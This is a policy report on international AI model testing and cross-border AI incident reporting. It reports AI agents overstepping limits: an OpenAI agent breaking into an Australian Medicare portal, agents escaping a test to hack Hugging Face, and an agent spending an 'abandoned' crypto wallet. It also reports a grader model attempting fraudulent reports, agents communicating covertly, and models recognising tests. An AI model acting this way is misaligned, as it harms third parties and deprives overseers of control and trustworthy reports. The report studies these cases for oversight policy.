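The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot as a proof of concept. None of the pilot's tasks was dangerous. Korea AISI reported that testing in several languages was feasible and that the institutes needed to align their methods.

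The 2025 language exercise showed why aligning tests across countries is hard. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* how two models handled requests involving crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. Human annotators found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Answers in other languages were usually a little less safe than those in English. Encouragingly, more than 80% of the mismatches with English arose because the model had answered differently, but the rest came from how annotators judged the answers. In one case the French and English answers were similar, but only the French annotator thought they were detailed enough to help someone disable copyright protection.

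Translation and local law also changed what some prompts tested. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds more innocent. Another prompt tested whether a model would supply the text of a copyrighted poem, T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a model would have done nothing wrong by supplying it there.

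The choice of grader could matter even more. For one model, Japanese annotators judged 81 of 400 answers unacceptable, and the AI grader missed 40 of those. If one government had relied on the annotators and another on the AI, they would have reported failure rates of 20% and 10% from the same answers.

Agents were harder to test. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the July 2025 exercise, which gave two models simulated tools and tasks that involved fraud or sensitive information. The average pass rates were about 46% and 23%. Each model attempted each task only once per language, so a 46% pass rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, and many of the gaps between languages could be due to chance. The report also gives two different English baselines for the same model, a 60% pass rate from the French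 team and 57% from the Canadian team.

A pass also meant different things in different tasks. Models passed if they refused a malicious request but failed if they refused a harmless one. The French institute concluded that a single overall pass rate was extremely difficult to interpret. The Canadian institute found that models seemed better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in files or web pages when tested in Farsi. It suspects that they simply struggled to follow instructions in Farsi, in which case a government would be wrong to read the pass rate as evidence of good safeguards. The institute expects the models to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

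In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, two AI graders disagreed with people an average of about 23% and 28% of the time, more often than in the language exercise.

The hacking tests came closest to a real comparison between countries, since three institutes ran the same models. They started from a common baseline, with ten attempts per task, and then each varied different settings. The choice of tasks mattered most. One model solved about two thirds of the puzzles in an easier public set and about a tenth of those in a harder one. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on the easier set by 39% and barely affected the other's. (The report's summary swaps the two models, but its detailed results agree on which one got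 worse.)

Some failures had little to do with the models. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to that mistake. In another, the agent could not download a file that was available to anyone with a web browser. A keyword search found possible faults of this kind in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. An institute that fixed these faults could report a higher score for the same model than one that had not noticed them.

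This design shows which settings affect the results when everyone uses the same tasks, but not how much the institutes' results would have differed if each had chosen its own tasks and done its own elicitation, as governments normally do.

The closest example of a direct comparison is the joint work of the American and British AI safety institutes. In late 2024 they tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published the findings together. Two sets of tests might catch a danger that one team would miss. But when the results differ, it is hard to tell whether the cause was the tasks, the methods used to elicit the model's abilities, or chance. To find out, both teams would also have to run some of the same tasks.

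The Network does not seem to have run another exercise since these. In November 2026, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no published exercise after July 2025 (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). The Network's Seoul meeting in July 2026 mainly produced written guidance. Japan and South Korea held their first joint technical workshop that October, with 30 people over two days (Kanehiro Akinai, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*, 2026), but it was not a joint test. The published numbers therefore come from models now far behind the frontier.

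### Unequal access to models

The exercises mostly used open models, which were easy to share because anyone can download them. But governments worry most about powerful models that companies have not yet released. Britain's institute has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) expected the EU and Canadian bodies to rely on partnerships with Britain and the United States for frontier work, partly because they had less access to the leading companies.

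Unequal access makes scores hard to compare. One institute may test an early version with the safeguards off and read the model's reasoning, while another tests the public version through an ordinary account. If the first reports more dangerous abilities, its staff may be more skilled, or they may only have had better access. The second institute can't find out which by repeating the test without the same access.

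Access was uneven inside the joint exercises too. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models, and they found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing for the 2025 agent exercise, but Singapore ran and scored them with its own tools. Canada is rich, so money alone does not explain the pattern, and it is unclear from the documents whether either country wanted a larger role.

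This matters for trust as well as fairness. The AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute had Kiswahili speakers well placed to spot the errors, but it did not control the grader. A government that receives only the outputs of someone else's test can check the grading but not what the tester left out.

### Tests that nobody can share

The institutes could exchange tasks freely because nearly all of them came from public datasets. Sharing a secret task among ten governments would increase the chance that it leaks and ends up in a model's training data.

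Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons are even harder to share, because they contain sensitive knowledge, and none of the three exercises included them. Success with public hacking puzzles and fraud tasks is therefore weak evidence that governments could do the same in biology.

Two institutes could partly check whether their results are comparable by running a shared public test alongside their own secret ones. If their results on the public test matched, a difference on the secret tests would more likely come from the tasks than from careless testing. But a team that runs public tests well may still be bad at drawing out a model's knowledge of pathogens. Confidential testing technology might eventually let one government use another's secret test without seeing it.

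### Models that suspect a test

Repeating a test in another country normally makes the result more believable, but repetition helps less if the model can detect that it is being tested both times.

In the 2025 agent exercise, Seah and colleagues found a few cases where a model seemed to detect that its environment was simulated. They counted at least two in English for one model and five for the other. One agent filled in an official application with a made-up identity, while warning that people should use "such simulations responsibly". The researchers attributed many of these cases to unrealistic tools.

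Suspicion is much more common in a recent frontier model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives people or breaks rules. The two findings come from different kinds of test, so they do not measure a trend.

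If a model behaves well while considering that it might be in a test, the tester can't tell from that test alone whether it would do the same when it believed the situation was real. It may behave the same way in both cases. Similarly, a model that recognised a test of ability could deliberately do badly.

A safety certificate based on such tests would therefore provide less assurance than it appeared to. It could record that the model behaved well under the test conditions, and that the model flagged a possible test almost every time. A second government running the same test would probably see the same good behaviour, and both governments could be wrong for the same reason. More realistic tests would help, as would publishing how often the model flagged a possible test. The best check is probably to compare test results with records of the model's behaviour in real use, but developers hold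 most of those records, and a foreign government would have to persuade them to share.

### Do Chinese evaluators test for the same things?

Chinese and Western researchers look for much the same dangers. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, tested recent models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Most of these fit within the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice singles out, although the Code also includes radiological and nuclear weapons.

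The laboratory sorted models into green, yellow and red zones, where yellow is an early warning and red is an intolerable risk. It put no model in the red zone, but for biology and chemistry it could not rule out that most belonged in the yellow zone. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation that helped write the framework behind these tests, also runs a public monitoring platform. The platform scores Chinese and foreign models on cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, largely with public benchmarks.

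Official requirements differ much more than the research does. China's official test mostly covers content, and the American one covers only cyber abilities. Neither government has made Shanghai AI Lab's zones binding on its own companies.

Tests that cover similar categories don't necessarily produce comparable scores. Two laboratories can both test for "biological risk" while one asks multiple-choice questions and the other watches a model plan an experiment, and each can set its own warning threshold. The similarity that Jack Clark saw between Shanghai AI Lab's results and Anthropic's is one reader's comparison of separate tests. No Chinese institute has taken part in the Network's exercises, and the Mandarin section of the 2025 language report came from Australia.

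The two sides could most easily start with public tasks and open models. Both already have them, so neither would need to reveal a secret test or an unreleased model. If their scores differed, they could compare their settings one at a time, as the Network did with its hacking puzzles.

### Would one government act on another's result?

The exercises showed that institutes from different countries can, with a good deal of work, agree on a set of tasks, run them on the same models and find out why some of the results differ.

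These tests don't establish that a government would rely on a foreign result, because none of them asked a government to make a decision. Seah and colleagues say that test results were not their main focus, and both 2025 reports kept the scores anonymous. Nobody set a score at which a minister would delay a release or warn a power company. According to AISI, France's institute has since advised evaluators to settle at the start what decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step.

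Some institutes may rely on others because they can't do all the testing themselves. In 2024 Japan's institute planned to draw on evaluations by its foreign partners, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*. It is much easier to use a partner's findings as background than to rely on them when deciding whether a company may sell its model, especially if the company is foreign and its own government did the testing. The United States, home to most of the leading Western developers, did not take part in the most recent exercise.

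A more demanding exercise would give two institutes the same unreleased model and equal access to it. Each would design its own tests and write down beforehand what result would lead it to act. They would share their conclusions only after both had finished. If the conclusions differed, their governments would have to decide whether to act on the more worrying one.

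## What must developers report today, to whom and how fast?

Governments can test what a model might do, but they mostly depend on its developer to learn what it has actually done. In December 2026, the law rarely required developers to report this. California and the European Union had reporting duties in force for frontier developers, but these usually applied only after someone had died or suffered serious harm. None of the main regimes required anyone to warn a country outside it.

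### What a reporting duty has to settle

The trigger, meaning the kind of event that creates a duty to report, matters most. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It lists four "critical safety incidents":

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
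- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
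- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A developer would therefore have no duty to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until the theft led to death or injury. The article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy reprinted omits this condition when it lists weight theft among the events that SB 53 covers. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) quotes a wider version that includes property damage, but that wording comes from the law's whistleblower protections and doesn't govern what companies must report.

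Their main criticism still applies. A developer may see its model help with a biological weapon, or discover that the model's weights have been stolen, but the harm happens later and outside the developer's systems. If the law requires reports only after confirmed harm, the one company that saw the warning sign may never have to disclose it. Of California's four reporting triggers, only the one about deception applies before anyone is hurt.

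Gomez and colleagues also object that the rules assess each incident separately. The chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour at its peak. One image might count as a moderate harm, but the total harm was much worse, and SB 53 has no rule for combining them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act does require banks and other financial firms to combine IT incidents that share a cause. It also uses measurable thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption longer than 24 hours. The EU's AI Act refers to "serious harm to a person's health", which a developer would struggle to measure, while California's threshold of 50 casualties is clear but very high.

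SB 53 requires developers to report incidents. Members of the public can also report them through the state's online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Outside testers don't have to report. This gap matters because, according to the British law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the company Irregular ran tests for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models accidentally had internet access. The law also doesn't protect such testers from retaliation for reporting, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

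California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York will give them 72 hours from when they either decide that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. New York's rule is harder to evade because a company can't extend the deadline by putting off a decision about whether an incident occurred. But in both states, the deadline doesn't start running if nobody checks the logs. First reports made on a very short deadline will often be wrong, so both states let developers correct them later. If lives are in immediate danger, both require developers to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

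Companies will be more candid if they trust the recipient to keep their reports private. California exempts the reports from public records requests, though state officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. Even those readers may get versions with trade secrets redacted, CalMatters (2025) reported. But confidentiality does not protect a company from lawsuits over what it admits, and SB 53 offers no immunity. In aviation, by contrast, Gomez and colleagues point to international rules under which investigators examine near misses without assigning blame. A developer without such protection has good reason to interpret the reporting triggers narrowly. California's fine for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

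### The rules in December 2026

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The insurance and risk publisher IRMI describes the act's reporting provisions. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

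The EU's AI Act has separate incident-reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, and for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Developers of those general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the voluntary Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for doing so.

| Regime | Status | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
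|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days | State Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days, or less for the worst cases | Regulator in the EU country where it happened |
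| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force | The same harms | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, in use | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | Same as above |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | In force | Network incidents above a set severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Cyberspace regulators and, in some cases, police |
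| South Korea's AI Framework Act | In force | No trigger for individual incidents | None | Science ministry receives the results of safety measures |

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, 2 August 2028. In practice, incident reporting for these systems must also wait, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply yet. The amendment left the duty for general-purpose models in place.

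The Code gives signatories two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. These deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must send updates at least every four weeks while the problem continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code also asks for data on related near misses, but only as background to a serious incident.

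China has the shortest deadlines, but they apply to whoever operates the affected network. A Chinese hospital would have to report an AI-driven attack on its computers within hours, while the developer whose model carried out the attack might not have to report anything. Separate rules from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to report illegal content when they find it, but set no deadline in hours. South Korea requires developers of the largest models to monitor and respond to safety incidents and to send the ministry the results of their safety measures, which serves more to check those measures than to warn of an incident.

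### A break-in at an Australian Medicare portal

Before dawn on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, so it tried the Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. There it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that, according to the government, the agent had accessed both public and non-public files.

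Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and the company emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

The table below applies each regime to the case. The dates assume that OpenAI's reporting deadlines run from 12 August, though it may have known slightly earlier.

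| Regime | Was the break-in reportable? | Deadline if it had been | Would Australia have heard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No. It caused no known death or injury and was far below the threshold for catastrophic harm | 27 August | No. The law lists only American recipients |
| New York's RAISE Act | No. The law had not taken effect, and the event probably would not have qualified | 15 August | Possibly, if officials chose to share it |
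| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No. The duty was on hold, and the portal was outside the EU | 27 August | No |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Probably not. None of the listed harms clearly occurred | No fixed date | Not automatically |
| EU Code of Practice | Arguably, as a cybersecurity breach | 17 August | Not automatically |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | No. The portal was not a Chinese network | Within hours of discovery | No |
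| South Korea's AI Framework Act | No. It has no duty to report single incidents | None | No |

The Code comes closest to requiring a report. OpenAI has signed it, and an agent that breaks into a government server has plainly breached someone's security. But the company could argue that reading some program files on a statistics site was not "serious". It could also point out that the agent was internal and that the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. The Commission's guidelines weaken the second argument, because they apply the duties for systemic-risk models throughout the model's life cycle. Even if OpenAI had reported the break-in, the report would have gone to Brussels.

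New York's law lets officials pass reports to "other governmental entities", and the provision doesn't say that these must be American. California's officials may share reports only with recipients on a closed list. The difference could matter to other countries, though neither state has to tell a foreign government anything.

Every fixed deadline in the table would have fallen before OpenAI's email, by 14 to 26 days if we exclude China's. But 54 of the 83 days of delay had passed before OpenAI discovered the break-in on 12 August, and no deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened that period. Services Australia hadn't noticed the break-in either, so the only record of it that anyone examined was in OpenAI's logs. For this kind of incident, a duty to monitor agents while they work would probably help more than a shorter deadline. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all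 its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI said it had wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that collects the published accounts.

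The Australian side was slow too. OpenAI had written to an inbox where the public sends security tips. Services Australia checked it once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. A reporting duty therefore needs a named recipient who knows what to do with the message. Whether an incident this small should go to another government at all depends on the criteria for escalation.

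### What reporting has produced so far

Mandatory reporting had produced no official public count of frontier AI incidents by the start of December 2026. The first annual summary from California's emergency office is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. California's summary will combine the incidents and remove names, so a foreign government may not be able to tell whether any incident involved its own systems. LawAI also finds it unclear what consequences a report will have.

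California's law did not cover the most prominent incident of the year. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Trowers & Hamlins concluded that OpenAI was not legally required to disclose the hack.

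The public has learned much more from voluntary disclosure. On 16 September OpenAI published six cases of AI misbehaviour, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). By mid-October OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases.

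*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's latest disclosures. All four incidents happened in June, but OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, which the company marked "critical", an agent got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online, after reasoning that the owner had "effectively abandoned" the money.

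Most of the 19 cases date from May or June. The agents of that period may have behaved unusually badly, or OpenAI may just have searched that period most thoroughly after the Hugging Face hack. A company that checks its logs carefully will report more incidents than one that doesn't, so a simple count could make the more careful company look worse. For example, Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations when it reviewed 141,006 test sessions after OpenAI's disclosure.

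The published cases also suggest that SB 53 covers little. The closest to a reportable incident may be one from 6 October, in which a model that OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings. That resembles the kind of deception of a developer that the law covers. But the law requires a report only if the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer makes that judgement first.

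Voluntary disclosure has limits because OpenAI chooses what to publish and when, and can stop at any time. It did not name the government whose hospital data its agent took, so officials elsewhere can't tell from the published account whether the website was theirs. Still, the 19 cases gave lawmakers evidence they had not received through the mandatory system. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) said in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, that the state would need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Eight days later, state officials recommended expanding incident reporting and giving California the power to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California,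 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

### Can countries combine their reports?

The main attempt at a common format is the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. The OECD is a group of mostly wealthy countries that develops shared policy standards. Its framework has 29 criteria for describing an incident, a few of them mandatory. It is meant to let officials compare incidents across countries and industries, identify high-risk systems, and assess effects on people and the environment. Countries can adapt their response to their own laws.

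The framework is voluntary, sets no deadline for reports and doesn't specify who should receive them. None of the laws in the tables above requires developers to use it, and no government appears to have adopted it as a binding standard. The European Commission came fairly close in September 2025, when it published draft guidance on serious incidents and said it wanted to align with the OECD's work.

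Critics can argue that legal definitions differ too much for a common form to help. Gomez and colleagues note that the OECD itself found that laws and databases differ on whether near misses count and whether harm must have occurred. Companies also use different categories. OpenAI estimates how many ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic measures conversations with "disempowerment potential". These categories overlap, but their figures can't be added together.

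A common proposal is for governments to keep their own definitions of an incident but share a small set of basic facts. California and New York already do this. Both ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. OpenAI could have supplied three of these for the Medicare break-in, since it happened on 19 June, an agent got into a government server, and the model was internal. OpenAI would have struggled only to give reasons the incident qualifies, because it did not meet California's definition.

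A shared core would make existing reports easier to compare, and governments could agree on one fairly quickly. But it wouldn't lead developers to file reports that no law requires, or make incident totals comparable across jurisdictions. If California counted no incidents in a year and the EU counted ten, the difference might come entirely from the Code's broader reporting trigger.

Governments could also accept reports filed under each other's rules without merging their laws. California may let developers comply with SB 53 by following a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict. New York has a similar provision but still requires a copy of each report. Both provisions cover only American federal rules, but a country could extend the approach to a trusted foreign regime. New York's version is the better model because the local regulator would still see what had happened.

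To catch cases like the Medicare break-in, countries would also need to share at least one reporting trigger. The article reprinted by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy proposes a standard definition of an incident and a reporting deadline of about 72 hours. The definition would include weight theft, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failures of biological safeguards and "behaviors outside intended limits". That last category would cover the Medicare break-in, but also a huge number of trivial mistakes. A better starting point might be any case in which an AI agent gains unauthorised access to another organisation's computers. Such access is fairly clear-cut, and many countries already treat it as a crime when a person does it. This trigger would have covered both the Medicare and Hugging Face cases before anyone had to calculate the damage.

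## When should an AI incident be reported to other countries?

The laws that require AI companies to report incidents to a regulator don't say when the regulator must warn a foreign government. Australia learned of the Medicare break-in only from OpenAI's email, and its prime minister later described the case to other governments in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

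*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed proposal for filling this gap. It examines the EU and Californian rules alongside eight sets of arrangements from other fields, including disaster relief, banking, aviation and cybersecurity. The EU already has a procedure for cyber incidents at essential services such as hospitals and power companies. The operator sends an early warning within 24 hours, and a network of national crisis officials steps in if the incident overwhelms one member state or seriously affects two. But the procedure covers only EU countries, and it applies to AI incidents only when they disrupt one of those services. The arrangements for disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents cover many more countries.

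### How countries report outbreaks and nuclear accidents

Under the International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, each government has an office that assesses worrying health events. It asks four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

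If any two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. An unusual disease that might spread therefore qualifies even if officials don't yet know its cause or how serious it is. Governments must always report smallpox, wild polio, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza, without going through the questions. The WHO's director-general decides separately whether to declare an international emergency.

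Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a country to give notice if radiation from an accident could cross a border and endanger people on the other side, so a small accident near a border can require notice that a larger one with only domestic effects would not. The seven-level scale of nuclear accidents, introduced four years later, helps officials explain an accident to the public but doesn't determine whether they must report it.

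Compliance has been patchy in some of the best-known cases. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no government reported one. At the end of 2019, the WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from public sources and had to ask China for details, which arrived on 3 January. We can't calculate a compliance rate from these cases, because nobody can count the events that governments hid.

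In both cases, outsiders noticed anyway, because radiation reaches other countries' sensors and sick people turn up in hospitals. AI incidents have no natural detector like these. A thief can copy a model's weights without any visible effect, and a victim may not know which model attacked it. Gomez and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than a third of recent AI incidents could not be traced to a known developer.

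Private companies also build the models and hold most of the evidence. A government can't pass on a warning it never received, so a duty to report to other states would depend on domestic laws that require companies to report incidents. Commercial secrecy makes this harder, because a useful report might have to describe what an unreleased model can do and which safeguard failed, information that competitors and attackers would want. Thresholds from other industries don't carry over easily either. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns against the analogy with the nuclear and aviation industries, which use precise numerical thresholds.

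### Eight questions for an AI incident

The procedure that Gomez and colleagues propose has three possible results. Escalation mobilises other governments, an alert gives them information or asks for help, and the remaining incidents need no international action. Officials work through eight questions in order:

1. **Did AI help cause the incident?** Officials also record how confident they are. Doubtful cases stay in the process while they investigate.
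2. **Is the system in scope?** Some laws exclude military systems, but the researchers propose no exclusions.
3. **Is there an immediate danger?** This means that a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment, or that the developer lacks a confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down. Any of these leads straight to escalation.
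4. **Is the incident part of a pattern?** Officials look for related incidents in the past 30 days if the link is a shared technical fault, 60 days if it is a similar use or group of users, and 90 days if different models behaved in the same way. They then add up the harm.
5. **How bad is the harm?** Officials escalate if any one type of harm reaches the top two levels of a five-level scale, "severe" or "catastrophic".
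6. **Is it crossing borders?** Confirmed harm in two or more countries leads to escalation. So does continuing spread across borders if another country must help contain it or if the harm is irreversible. Other continuing spread across borders leads to an alert.
7. **Will permanent damage in one country affect others?** If so, officials escalate even though the incident itself is over.
8. **Was it a serious near miss?** Officials send an alert if the harm would have been severe and the same failure could happen in other developers' systems or other countries.

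The immediate dangers work like the four diseases that always require a report. Unlike California's law, they cover stolen weights before anyone is hurt.

The researchers tried the questions on ten cases:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Grok produced sexual deepfakes on a huge scale | Escalate |
| ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
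| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign | Escalate |
| Pro-Kremlin sites planted false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | Alert |
| An AI agent publicly defamed a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Police in India stopped an alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unknown | No action |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets | No action |
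| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user before a school shooting in Canada | No action |

Dropping the Israeli case doesn't fit the researchers' own rules. They dropped it because it was military, but their second question excludes nothing, and they say the case would otherwise have scored at the top of the scale. They also give two explanations for escalating the deepfakes. In one passage they attribute the decision to the total harm, but in another they say that no single type of harm reached "severe" and that the spread across borders decided it.

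Gradual harm was the hardest to handle. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed the signs listed in the table. This harm has no start date and occurs wherever people use the product. It would therefore count as cross-border every day, and officials would have to escalate it permanently or learn to ignore it. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado suggest agreeing on an acceptable baseline and escalating when the rate changes too much. Banks already treat fraud losses in a similar way. But AI companies would first have to measure the same thing.

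The severity scale also relies on tangible outcomes such as injuries and financial losses, so it captures little psychological harm, and it makes no adjustment when the victims are children. The time limits are also a problem, because investigators linked the incidents in the Russian campaign months or years after they happened, well past the 90-day limit. Three of the four incidents left no useful trace in any AI developer's systems, and intelligence agencies, journalists and outside auditors had to connect them. Someone would therefore have to combine reports from several companies with information from outside the industry.

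### Would the Hugging Face break-in have qualified?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company with users around the world. They ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also reached four other public services using login details that were already exposed online.

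Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and advised its users to replace their access tokens. It knew an autonomous AI system was responsible but not whose model it was, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company linked the alarm to the break-in the next day and told Hugging Face on 21 July.

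No government is known to have applied the eight questions to this case. The answers below are judgements based on what was known on each date.

| Question | 16 July, developer unknown | 21 July, developer known |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI help cause it? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it in scope? | Yes | Yes |
| Immediate danger? | Arguably yes, since nobody had confirmed that they could stop the agents | Probably not, since OpenAI had begun shutting down the test runs |
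| Part of a pattern? | No known link | Yes, OpenAI had seen related behaviour in its own systems |
| Severe harm? | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| Crossing borders? | Possibly | Possibly, but the spread seemed to have stopped |
| Permanent damage affecting others? | Unclear | Probably not |
| Serious near miss? | Probably | Probably, and other developers' agents could do the same |
| **Result** | **Arguably escalate** | **Alert** |

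The case for escalating the incident was strongest early on, when officials would have known the least about it. On 16 July, governments could have asked every major developer to check whether the agents were theirs. The agents were still breaking into OpenAI's network then, so a quick check might have stopped them up to three days earlier.

An alert on 21 July would also have been useful, because it could have prompted every developer to search its records for similar break-ins, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure.

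Two officials could still disagree about the immediate danger. The detailed question is whether the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene, and OpenAI could claim it had that ability once it started shutting down the runs. The paper's summary describes a system that "has evaded the control" of its developer, which these agents clearly had. Treaty drafters would need to choose one wording.

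Even a perfect reporting rule would have worked only if OpenAI understood its own warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and gaining forbidden internet access. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the earlier behavior was, and the tests resumed a few days later.

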